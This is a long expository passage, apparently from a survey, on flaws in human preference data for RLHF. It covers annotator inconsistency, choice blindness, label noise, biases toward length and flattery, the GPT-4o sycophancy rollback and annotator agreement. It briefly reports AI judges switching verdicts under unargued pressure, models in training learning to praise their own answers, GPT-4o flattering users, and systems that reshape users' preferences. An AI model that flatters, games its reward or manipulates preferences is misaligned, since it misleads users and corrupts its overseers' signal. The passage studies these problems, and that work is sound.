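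The 35.7% inconsistency rate for PluriHarms rests on only seven pairs of requests, which received 673 pairs of ratings. In four of the seven, the two requests differ in substance. For example, one request about objects used for self-injury explains that the person wants to avoid the risks, and the other doesn't. The 35.7% includes 106 cases in which people rated the requests in such a pair more than 15 points apart in the direction the researchers thought correct. A closer analysis in the paper leaves 78 inconsistent cases, or 11.6%.

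The other three pairs, which the researchers judged equivalent, are more informative:

| Pair of requests | Average harm ratings | People whose two ratings differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives, or its chief executive, studied | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| How to reverse-engineer an app, for security research or while studying security testing | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
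| How to override a reactor's boron controls and ignore alarms, or manipulate its boron levels and suppress the automatic shutdown | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

One person rated the first reactor request 100 and the second 0. The researchers had excluded people who failed attention checks, so they doubt that carelessness explains such cases. For a reward model, the average ratings matter more than individual cases. Many people changed their minds about the app, but in both directions, so the changes cancel with enough annotators. Ratings of the reactor requests moved mostly in one direction, so averaging still leaves a gap of 15 points.

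If the reactor requests are equivalent, that gap is a systematic error. But a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent. PluriHarms had also used a language model to write eleven versions of each request, from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept up to two. If the reactor requests are two versions of the same request, the model wrote them to differ in harmfulness.

### Do inconsistent annotators change the verdict?

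Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the most inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. They grouped the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and gave each annotator an inconsistency ratio:

ratio = variance of the person's ratings within a theme / average variance of random groups of their ratings

A ratio near 1 means that a person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated requests. Annotators with below-median ratios rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than the others. The correlation between the ratio and the average harm rating was −0.65. Age, education, politics and other traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so developers couldn't use them to screen for inconsistency in advance.

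To see the effect on verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote, with 50 as the threshold for "harmful". The verdict changed on 17 of the 150 requests when they drew only from the more consistent half of annotators, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%. Removing the less consistent half would then change 17 verdicts, or 11.3%.

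The ratio may also measure something other than inconsistency, because the requests within a theme differ in how harmful they are. Consider two people who each rate three requests about weapons, from mild to extreme, and three harmless ones:

| | Weapons requests | Harmless requests | Ratio for weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict person | 90, 95, 100 | 10, 10, 10 | 0.01 |
| Lenient person | 10, 40, 90 | 0, 0, 0 | 1.25 |

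The lenient person's ratings rise sensibly with the danger, but the ratio makes them look worse than random. Lenient people could therefore get high ratios without ever contradicting themselves, which would explain at least some of the correlation. Filtering out lenient people would make the verdicts stricter, but not necessarily more accurate.

Ghafouri and colleagues didn't train any reward models, and they say it remains an open question whether filtering or reweighting annotators would improve one. Their evidence shows that some people contradict themselves badly, but not how often this happens or how much worse it makes the resulting assistant.

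### Defending a choice one didn't make

In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of faces and then secretly swapped the photographs. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and often explained in detail why they had chosen the face they had rejected. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and Wu tested for it among people comparing AI answers.

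Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public set of human preference data from Anthropic. After half of the choices, a new page showed one answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. For four of the 20 choices, the page instead showed the answer the participant had rejected. Participants did not report 91% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none of theirs.

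Language models sorted the written reasons, and Wu checked the results:

| What the participant wrote | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Reported that this wasn't the answer they had chosen | 9.0% |
| Gave reasons that fit the answer they had originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fit the answer they had rejected | 21.0% |
| Gave only vague praise, such as "Good response. I like it" | 35.5% |

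Participants clearly adopted the substituted answer in about a fifth of the swaps. One participant had picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but when shown the other answer, which wrongly describes Lucifer as a planet, praised it as "specific and accurate". In another third of the swaps, people seem to have remembered their real choice without objecting to the answer on the page. Some may have noticed the mistake and not thought it worth mentioning. Nine people who had reported no swaps described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards.

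The experiment doesn't show that 91% of preferences are unstable. In normal practice, the software records the label when the annotator clicks, and nobody swaps anything before that. Each participant's original click was a usable label, and Wu never asked anyone to repeat a comparison. Wu lists such a test as future work and also acknowledges that the experiment's page showed only one answer, while professional annotation tools often keep both in view.

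If a software fault records the wrong answer as the annotator's choice after the click, the annotator probably won't notice, even when asked to explain the choice. Written reasons are also weaker evidence of what drove a choice than they appear. Wu cites earlier studies in which swapping people's choices changed which faces they later chose and even how they intended to vote, so an undetected fault could also affect the annotator's later labels.

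### Would AI judges do better?

Wu ran a similar test on fifteen language models, using 200 pairs of answers. Each model chose one answer from each pair and explained why. Wu then calmly thanked the model for choosing the other answer and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the mistake at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time.

This test was easier than the human one, because the model's own choice and reasons were still in the conversation. When the first reply contained only the choice, four models accepted the mistake significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's rate, for example, rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six others still caught nearly every mistake.

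Pressure had a much stronger effect. In another version, the message correctly stated the model's choice but said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. It offered no argument. The median model switched 91.4% of the time. (This figure covers thirteen models, because a coding error spoiled the condition for two.)

The fifteen models, which include GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, are older or smaller than the leading models of late 2026. The swap test has the same limitation for AI judges as for people. A judge model normally gives its verdict once, and the training software stores it unchallenged. The pressure test is relevant when a judge reads text meant to influence it, as when models in training learned to praise their own answers.

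### Damage that accuracy hides

The last experiment in Wu's paper tests how wrong labels affect a reward model, whatever their cause. Wu mentions one such cause, a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting the bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

The Bradley–Terry model predicts what random swaps should do. If people prefer A with probability p and a share s of the labels gets swapped, then the share of labels that favour A is

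p′ = (1 − s)·p + s·(1 − p)

With a true reward gap of 2, p is 0.88, and a reward model that fits the swapped labels learns a smaller gap:

| Labels swapped | Labels that favour A | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88% | 2.00 |
| 10% | 80% | 1.42 |
| 20% | 73% | 0.99 |
| 30% | 65% | 0.63 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

A keeps the higher score as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. Developers usually test a reward model by its accuracy, the share of new comparisons in which it scores the preferred answer higher. Accuracy ignores the size of the gap between scores, so it can stay high while the gap shrinks. If all gaps shrank in proportion, developers could compensate by weakening the penalty β. But swapped labels shrink large gaps proportionally more, so the reward model loses some of its ability to tell a serious fault from a slight one. With 10% of labels swapped, a gap of 4 falls to 2.05,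 while a gap of 0.5 falls only to 0.40.

Wu trained two small reward models on 160,800 comparisons from HH-RLHF, swapping different shares of the labels. The average gap between the scores for preferred and rejected responses halved when about 16% of labels were swapped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. Yet the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%.

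Swapping half the labels lowered accuracy by 17.4 points, to the level of guessing, so a drop of 4.5 points is about a quarter of the way to guessing. A developer who could compare the model with one trained on clean labels would probably notice the drop, but developers often have only one dataset and don't know what accuracy it should give.

To test whether swapped labels affect an assistant's answers, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 requests and selected the one each reward model scored highest. The clean reward model then scored the selected answers. The more labels had been swapped, the less the selected answers improved on a random one, and with half the labels swapped there was no improvement. Yet the corrupted models' own scores for the selected answers kept rising as the number of candidates grew. When the labels were pure noise, the smaller model tended to give higher scores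 to answers with more characters.

Which labels are wrong also matters. Wu ran two more tests with 30% of the labels swapped, choosing the pairs with the largest reward gaps in one and the smallest in the other. Swapping the clear cases left the reward signal largely intact, while swapping the close ones nearly destroyed it. The test on close pairs is a better model of consistent bias than of ordinary indecision. People are most likely to waver on close pairs, but an annotator who wavers picks each answer about half the time, whereas Wu reversed every one of these labels.

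## Inferring a reward from flawed choices

Mistaken choices would do less harm if a learner could recognise them, but that requires an assumption about how people turn what they want into choices. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. Most people would say that the student wanted to be on time and planned badly. But the behaviour also fits a student who plans perfectly and enjoys long nights of writing. An assistant that inferred the second explanation might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

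Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a reward from behaviour. Some ambiguity remains even if the person plans perfectly. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which actions are best. Neither does adding safe reward shaping, where the rewards for steps towards a goal and steps away from it cancel out. This is an example of the general result in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026). These ambiguities are fairly harmless, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that combining behaviour from several environments can reduce them. The ambiguity is much larger if the person might plan badly.

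### Five explanations of a smoker

Suppose a man smokes at parties and nowhere else. Each row of the table pairs a reward with a planner, meaning a rule that turns a reward into behaviour, and every pair predicts exactly what he does:

| What he wants | How he acts on it | How a system could serve that want |
|---|---|---|
| Not to smoke | Sensibly, except that he gives in at parties | Help him refuse at parties |
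| To smoke at parties and nowhere else | Perfectly | Offer him cigarettes at parties |
| To smoke everywhere except at parties | He always does what he wants least | Offer him cigarettes everywhere else |
| Nothing | He follows fixed habits | Anything at all |
| To smoke | As in the first row, but with every want reversed | Offer him cigarettes everywhere |

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that any behaviour is compatible with any reward, given a suitable planner (a way of turning rewards into actions). This is because a planner may ignore the reward and produce the observed behaviour regardless. Watching the person for longer doesn't help, since the proof already assumes that the observer can predict everything they will do. Without further assumptions, whatever the system does, it falls short under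 some possible reward by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

Scientists often face several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward. Their argument has three steps:

- Any planner and reward together generate the behaviour, so a program for the pair needs only a short addition to become a program for the behaviour. The behaviour is therefore hardly more complex than the simplest pair.
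- A program for the behaviour also needs only a short addition to become one of the strange pairs, such as the man who wants nothing and follows habits. These pairs are therefore close to the simplest possible.
- Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only a few more symbols, so a sensible explanation and its opposite are about equally simple.

These steps hold for any reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the strange ones. A sensible explanation has to specify every bias and its size, including why an irrelevant number seems to shift what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational.

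One can reasonably doubt the conjecture. If the brain produces behaviour roughly by wanting things and planning badly, the sensible explanation may be the shortest way to generate that behaviour, even if it is long. The strange pairs would then be slightly longer, because their programs would have to contain the sensible one. An argument similar to the one for the conjecture would also seem to show that simplicity can't identify the laws of physics, since anyone can write a "law" that just lists everything that happens.

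Simplicity would still give only weak protection against the reversed pair. Under the usual weighting, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, so two extra bits make the reversed pair a quarter as likely, and no later observation changes that ratio. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up by one of the paper's authors, points out that this is harmless in physics, where two theories with identical predictions are equally useful. It matters for preferences because a system that acts on the reversed reward does the opposite of what the person wants.

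### Adding assumptions

People work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which preferences are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that AI systems need such assumptions too.

Shah and colleagues tested two learners on simulated people who moved around a grid in search of valuable squares. Some of these people were short-sighted, some misjudged risks, and half also acted partly at random. One learner assumed that everyone plans in the same way on similar tasks. It started from the assumption that they plan almost perfectly, then adjusted this to fit their behaviour. A system using the rewards it inferred earned 86.4% of what was possible on average. Without the initial assumption of near-perfect planning, the figure was 2.6% for each of the 12 kinds of people, which suggests that the learner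 had learned nothing about what any of them wanted. The other learner was given the true rewards for 7,000 of 8,000 tasks and reached 89.5%.

Learning someone's biases also has a drawback, because the learner has to approximate how they plan. In tests on simulated people, a program that calculated plans exactly and assumed no biases did better than one that learned the biases for all six kinds of people who didn't act at random, scoring between 87.5% and 98.9%. For two of the kinds who did act at random, it scored only 8.7%. The tasks were forgiving, since a learner needed to know little more than which square was best.

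A person's bias can help reveal their preferences if the learner knows about the bias. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of someone who has to pass a hole to reach either of two prizes. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever prize they prefer, so their behavior doesn't show which one that is. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the prize they value more, which reveals their preference.

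RLHF relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the strong assumption that people choose the option with the higher reward more often than not, and that their errors are random. This rules out a reversed reward, under which people would usually choose the option they want less, but it also means that the reward model treats any consistent bias as something people want.

### When more data doesn't help

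Suppose answer A is correct and short, and its true reward is 1 higher than that of answer B, which is long and partly wrong. An annotator who judged only by the true rewards would pick A about 73% of the time. But an annotator who takes length as a sign of care might overrate B by 1.5. B would then seem better by 0.5, and this annotator would pick it about 62% of the time.

Compare this with a second annotator who has no such bias but clicks at random on 40% of comparisons. That annotator picks A about 64% of the time. The table shows the typical 95% range for A's estimated advantage as the number of comparisons grows:

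| Comparisons | Annotator who clicks at random 40% of the time | Annotator who favours length |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.16 to 0.98 | −0.90 to −0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.44 to 0.70 | −0.63 to −0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.53 to 0.61 | −0.54 to −0.46 |

Neither estimate approaches the true value of 1. Random clicks, like randomly swapped labels, shrink the right answer's lead without reversing it. The bias towards length puts the wrong answer ahead, and more data, even from additional annotators with the same bias, only makes the learner more confident in that ranking.

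If the developer knew that length was worth 1.5 to the annotator, they could subtract it. But the choices fit a true advantage of 1 with a length bias of 1.5 exactly as well as a true advantage of −0.5 with no bias. This is the smoker's problem on a small scale. Deciding between these explanations requires outside knowledge, such as checking which answer is correct, and even that doesn't determine how much extra detail people actually want.

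Experiments have found biases of this sort. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found that varying how assertive answers sounded skewed how many factual errors annotators perceived.

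People also approve of answers that agree with them. Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 people, including one in which participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Those who talked to a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They still rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. A reward based on those ratings would favour the flattering model.

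Some of the bias arises in reward models rather than coming directly from people. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj et al., 2025) tested pairs of answers in which one version exaggerated a feature such as length, jargon or flattery. Reward models and similar judges preferred the exaggerated version more than 60% of the time, and their preferences differed from people's in about 40% of cases. Across five such features, the average correlation between the feature and human choices was slightly negative (−0.12), while the correlation with a strong reward model's choices was positive (0.36). The researchers trace this partly to patterns in the training data, so a reward model can apparently turn a weak or accidental pattern in people's choices into a stronger preference.

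### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because its responses were sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also believes that users' feedback probably amplified the problem, because it can favour agreeable answers.

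The tests before release didn't prevent this. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the users' response. That trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences, so it shared the new reward's bias and couldn't reveal it.

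OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs signal from that of the other changes. The case therefore shows that a company with ample data can mistake approval for quality, but not how much of the flattery came from the ratings. Thumbs ratings also differ from annotators' comparisons because they come from the person the model is flattering. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

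### Reward collected or regret

Even an unbiased annotator can mislead a learner that misunderstands what they are judging. When people compare two clips of a robot, most methods assume that they prefer the clip in which the robot collects more reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people look instead at how good the robot's decisions were. They measure this by regret, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. When actions have predictable results, the formula is

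regret = V(start) − (reward collected + V(end))

Here V is the most reward that the robot could still earn from a given position. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal five steps away, so that V(start) is −5. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away:

| Clip | Reward collected | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the goal | −2 | −3 | 0 |
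| Two steps away from it | −2 | −7 | 4 |

Hardly anyone would be indifferent, but annotators would be if they judged by reward collected. Another of the paper's examples compares a car speeding towards a wall, which it hasn't hit yet, with a car that escapes a crash with a scrape. The first car has collected more reward, but most people would surely prefer the second.

Whether people judge by reward collected or by regret also affects what a learner can infer. If they compare clips of equal length by reward collected, adding 2 points to every step doesn't change any choice. But it turns a penalty of 1 per step into a bonus of 1 per step, so the robot does best by never reaching the goal. Or suppose people choose between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10. Annotators who judge purely by results, and never make random errors, will rank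 a win above the safe option and the safe option above a loss, whether the win is 9 or 11. The learner therefore can't tell from these rankings whether the gamble is worth taking, which it is only if the win exceeds 10. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited choices based on regret are enough to find a reward with the same best policies as the true one, while choices based on reward collected are not always enough.

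People recruited online also made choices after watching a vehicle make deliveries on a grid. Regret predicted these choices better than the reward collected did, and using it led to better policies. But using regret requires annotators to recognise good decisions, which is harder on a task they don't know well.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) explain why the usual assumption works as well as it does in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. If people judge by regret, the learned "reward" is a score for each decision. The best action in any situation scores 0 and every other action scores less. Training on these scores as though they were rewards leaves the best policies unchanged. But the learned scores are only approximate, and errors can make a loop of actions appear to earn points, as bad reward shaping does.

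The two assumptions mostly coincide when an annotator judges one complete answer from an assistant, but they differ in longer conversations. Before explaining the diagnosis, an assistant might ask how much the father already knows. The question is of little use by itself, but it improves the rest of the conversation. If the learned number is a reward, training that counts only the current reply wrongly ignores those later benefits. If the number scores the decision, it already includes them, and choosing the highest-scoring reply each time is correct. Knox and colleagues consider this second interpretation a better account of how companies train chat assistants.

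### Changing how people answer

Developers can also keep the formula and change how annotators answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this in three studies with a similar delivery game (*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, 2026). The vehicle lost 1 point per move, and gained 1 per coin and 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these values first, so the researchers could test how people turned a known reward into choices.

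In the first study, the screen displayed either the reward collected or the regret for each path. In the second, participants learned to calculate one of the two and practised with feedback. In the third, only the question changed. A control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while the others saw either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?".

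| Method | People per group | Choices moved towards reward collected? | Choices moved towards regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the numbers | 39 to 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, then choosing in a different game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Changing the question | 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Slightly, but not significantly |

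Developers can't display the numbers in practice, because that requires the reward they are trying to learn. Training people is feasible, but calculating regret seems to have tired them before they reached the second game. In that game, the untrained group's choices fitted regret better than the trained group's choices fitted reward collected, which supports the earlier finding about how people naturally judge.

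Rewording the question is the easiest method and the least predictable. In a follow-up study with ten people per group, tunnels sent the vehicle to random places, so a good decision could end badly. Asking which path people would prefer "to start with" was meant to make them consider where each path ended up, but it moved their choices significantly towards regret instead.

When people's choices matched the formula more closely, the learned reward was usually better, but training people to judge by the reward collected in the original game made it worse. The researchers think this happened because such choices leave out information, so developers also need to pick the right formula. The groups in the later studies were very small. The significance tests also appear to treat each choice as a separate observation, although each person made dozens, so the evidence is probably weaker than the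 p-values suggest.

### Clicks and impulses

Many systems infer what people want from their behavior instead of asking them to compare options. A video app, for example, looks at what its users watch, assuming that people choose what they prefer. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) examine what happens when people sometimes act on impulse. Even a company that sincerely wants its users to be happy can then fail if it sees only their engagement, such as how much they watch.

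A simplified version of their argument shows why. Someone opens an app to watch a video from a friend, which is worth 10 to them on reflection. The app then offers more videos, which they may watch on impulse:

| App | Extra videos watched | Value of each, after the cost of the time | Total videos | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly tempting | 1 | −1 | 2 | 9 |
| Very tempting | 4 | −1 | 5 | 6 |
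| Worth the time | 4 | +1 | 5 | 14 |

The very tempting app and the worthwhile one get the same engagement, so a reward based on viewing can't distinguish them. The user keeps returning to the tempting app because 6 is still better than nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues show that raising engagement can make users more or less happy, depending on which qualities of the content the company changes.

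In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) found signs that engagement on Twitter doesn't always reflect what users want. They asked users about posts chosen by the platform's engagement-based algorithm and about the newest posts from accounts they followed. The algorithm showed more angry and hostile political content, and users didn't prefer the political posts it selected. Ranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced the hostility, but it may also have shown them more of their own side's views. Survey answers are also an imperfect measure of what people want.

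### Preferences that the system changes

So far, the person's true reward has stayed fixed while the learner tries to find it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. Suppose a user values a cooking video at 1 and an angry political video at 0.2. After a month of political videos, they would value one at 3, and their opinion of cooking videos would be unchanged:

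| What the system shows | Value by the user's original preferences | Value by the user's preferences after a month |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking videos | 1 | 1 |
| Political videos | 0.2 | 3 |

A system that maximises a user's total ratings over a year will show political videos if the user rates them poorly for the first month but then comes to like them and rates them highly for the other eleven. This can happen without anyone designing the system to manipulate people, because adding up rewards counts a high rating the same whether the system found what the user liked or changed it.

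Carroll and colleagues find that a shorter planning horizon can partly help. A system that considers only today's rating will choose the cooking video, since 1 is more than 0.2. But the natural remedy for impulsive clicks and flattery is the opposite, to look further ahead, as OpenAI planned to do after the GPT-4o update. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction makes momentary approval less important, but it also lets a system gain more by changing what satisfies people.

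Judging everything by the user's original preferences would remove the incentive to change them, but it would also count against a music app that gradually taught someone to love jazz. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest instead treating a system as manipulative if it pushes people into situations where they act very badly as judged by their own reward. Applying this test requires already knowing that reward and how well people pursue it. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of serving someone whose preferences change, and found that each one either permits influence the person wouldn't want or makes the system too cautious to be useful.

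## How much annotators disagree, and why

A reward model for an assistant learns from the choices of many people. Even if each person had settled preferences and the model inferred those preferences perfectly, people would not all choose the same answers. Two annotators who compare the same pair of answers typically disagree about a quarter of the time.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the share of pairs on which two annotators pick the same answer. But annotators who tossed coins would agree on half the pairs, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

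κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators each pick answer A half the time and agree on 73% of pairs. If their choices were unrelated, they would both pick A on a quarter of the pairs and both pick B on another quarter, so they would agree on half the pairs by chance. Kappa is then (0.73 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.46.

Two annotators can agree about 73% of the time for very different reasons. Annotators might always agree on 46% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest, or every pair might divide people 84 to 16. In the first case a developer should look for the pairs that cause disagreement, but in the second every pair causes the same amount.

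Chance agreement also depends on the number of options and how often annotators choose each one. If two annotators each call 90% of requests harmless, they will agree on 82% by chance, so an observed agreement of 86% gives a kappa of only 0.22. More options lower chance agreement, which raises kappa for the same observed agreement. In *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use tools, two annotators agreed on 78.3% of 23 pairs. Kappa would be 0.57 with two equally popular options, but it was 0.658, which implies chance agreement of about 37%, roughly what three equally popular options would produce.

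When annotators also mark how much better one answer is, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. A gap of four steps then counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one, so weighted kappas can't be compared with ordinary ones.

### Agreement rates since 2020

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early use of RLHF on text, reports that annotators agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons. The researchers agreed with each other on 73%, so knowing the project well barely raised agreement. Rates ranged from about 65%, for the weakest annotators on the hardest comparisons, to about 85%.

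The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports that a team of about 40 contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. OpenAI screened the contractors, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat. A second, unscreened group agreed slightly more often (77.3%).

Anthropic took a looser approach in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), mostly letting annotators decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The annotators agreed with Anthropic's researchers about 63% of the time, which is a kappa of 0.26 if both groups chose each option equally often.

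More recent agreement rates are a little higher, but they come from different tasks. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, reports 70% agreement on which answer was more helpful and 86% on which was more harmless, so agreement depends on the question as well as on the annotators. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement on nearly 80% of 300 samples, and *RideWay* reports a rate of 78.3%.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons, seems to have almost no disagreement, with a reported weighted kappa of 0.890. The researchers credit strict recruitment and quality control, but also how they filtered the judgements. Three to five annotators judged each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The researchers then kept only the three judgements closest to one another, and dropped the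 pair if even those three were more than two points apart.

Suppose five annotators rate a pair of answers −2, −1, 1, 2 and 2. If only the three closest judgements (1, 2 and 2) are kept, the pair goes into the dataset as a clear win for the second answer, although two of the five annotators preferred the first. A kappa calculated after this filtering mostly measures how well the filter worked.

### Ten causes of disputes

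*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines the individual judgements behind two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four annotators. HelpSteer2, a forerunner of HelpSteer3, has about 12,000 pairs, each judged by three to five annotators. HelpSteer2's annotators scored each answer separately from 1 to 5, so the researchers treated the difference between the two scores as a preference.

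A study of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, counted a pair of answers as disputed if annotators disagreed about which was better, unless everyone had at most a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were disputed. In 11% and 15% of all pairs, respectively, some annotators clearly preferred one answer and others clearly preferred the other. Weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues report 0.878 for a filtered set of direct comparisons from the HelpSteer2 project.

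Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a dispute can have several causes:

| Cause of the dispute | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The request has several valid interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
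| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because the model says it is unable | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Response length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. One model wrote 356 words when asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and another wrote 53. Reward models tend to favour long answers, but people often disagree about how much detail they want.

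Annotators can also disagree because a request is unclear. One user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", referring to a common database program. One answer was an introduction from a "robust and scalable" server, while the other showed a command prompt ready for input. The user could have wanted either. Other disputes are about safety. When a user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one answer listed some and the other said there are none.

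These percentages are rough. The researchers developed the categories on 100 disputed pairs from each dataset, then three of them classified 50 new pairs from each to test the scheme. They agreed with each other only moderately, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. If the percentages come from 50 pairs, the true figure for errors in MultiPref could easily be between 7% and 26%, rather than 14%. The zeros for HelpSteer2 probably reflect the requests it contains, since many of MultiPref's requests came from a collection designed to provoke harmful answers.

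### Confident scores for disputed answers

A good reward model would give two answers similar scores when people are divided about them. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models don't do this, and neither do language models that act as judges. The table shows the average gap between the two answers' scores for one reward model trained on HelpSteer2, and how often a judge model named a winner in MultiPref instead of calling a tie:

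| Annotators' judgements | Gap between scores | Judge named a winner |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on the better answer | 1.57 | 73.1% |
| Disputed | 1.22 | 73.8% |
| Strongly disputed | 1.34 | 76.0% |
| Mostly called it a tie | 0.86 | 42.6% |

Part of the reason is that developers usually combine the judgements by majority vote before training. If three of four annotators prefer A, the reward model gets the same label as if all four did. Training on every judgement separately should help, because the Bradley–Terry model turns a 3–1 split into a reward gap of only 1.1. In practice, it shrank the reward gaps for all pairs and made the models no better at separating disputed pairs from agreed ones.

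A small gap would be ambiguous anyway, because indifferent annotators and evenly divided ones produce the same gap. To tell these apart, Zhang and colleagues trained distributional reward models, which predict a range of rewards for each answer. One version treats annotators' rewards for an answer as draws from a bell curve and predicts its average μ and spread σ. It counts a difference below 0.5 between an annotator's rewards for two answers as a tie, a difference between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a clear one.

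For example, suppose the average reward for A is 0.5 higher than for B. The predicted judgements depend heavily on how much that difference varies between people:

| Spread of the difference | Clearly A | Slightly A | Tie | Slightly B | Clearly B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 48% | 48% | 2% | 0% |
| 2 | 31% | 19% | 19% | 15% | 16% |

A standard reward model would give both cases the same gap. Training the distributional model means matching these predicted percentages to annotators' actual judgements.

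The researchers tested whether the models could recognise strongly disputed pairs. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random disputed pair as more divisive than a random agreed one, so guessing scores 0.5. Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. The best distributional models reached 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.648 on HelpSteer2, a gain of about 0.16, and predicted which answer people preferred about as well as the Bradley–Terry models did. But even these models put a disputed and an agreed pair in the wrong order more than a third of the time, so they can't replace asking several people.

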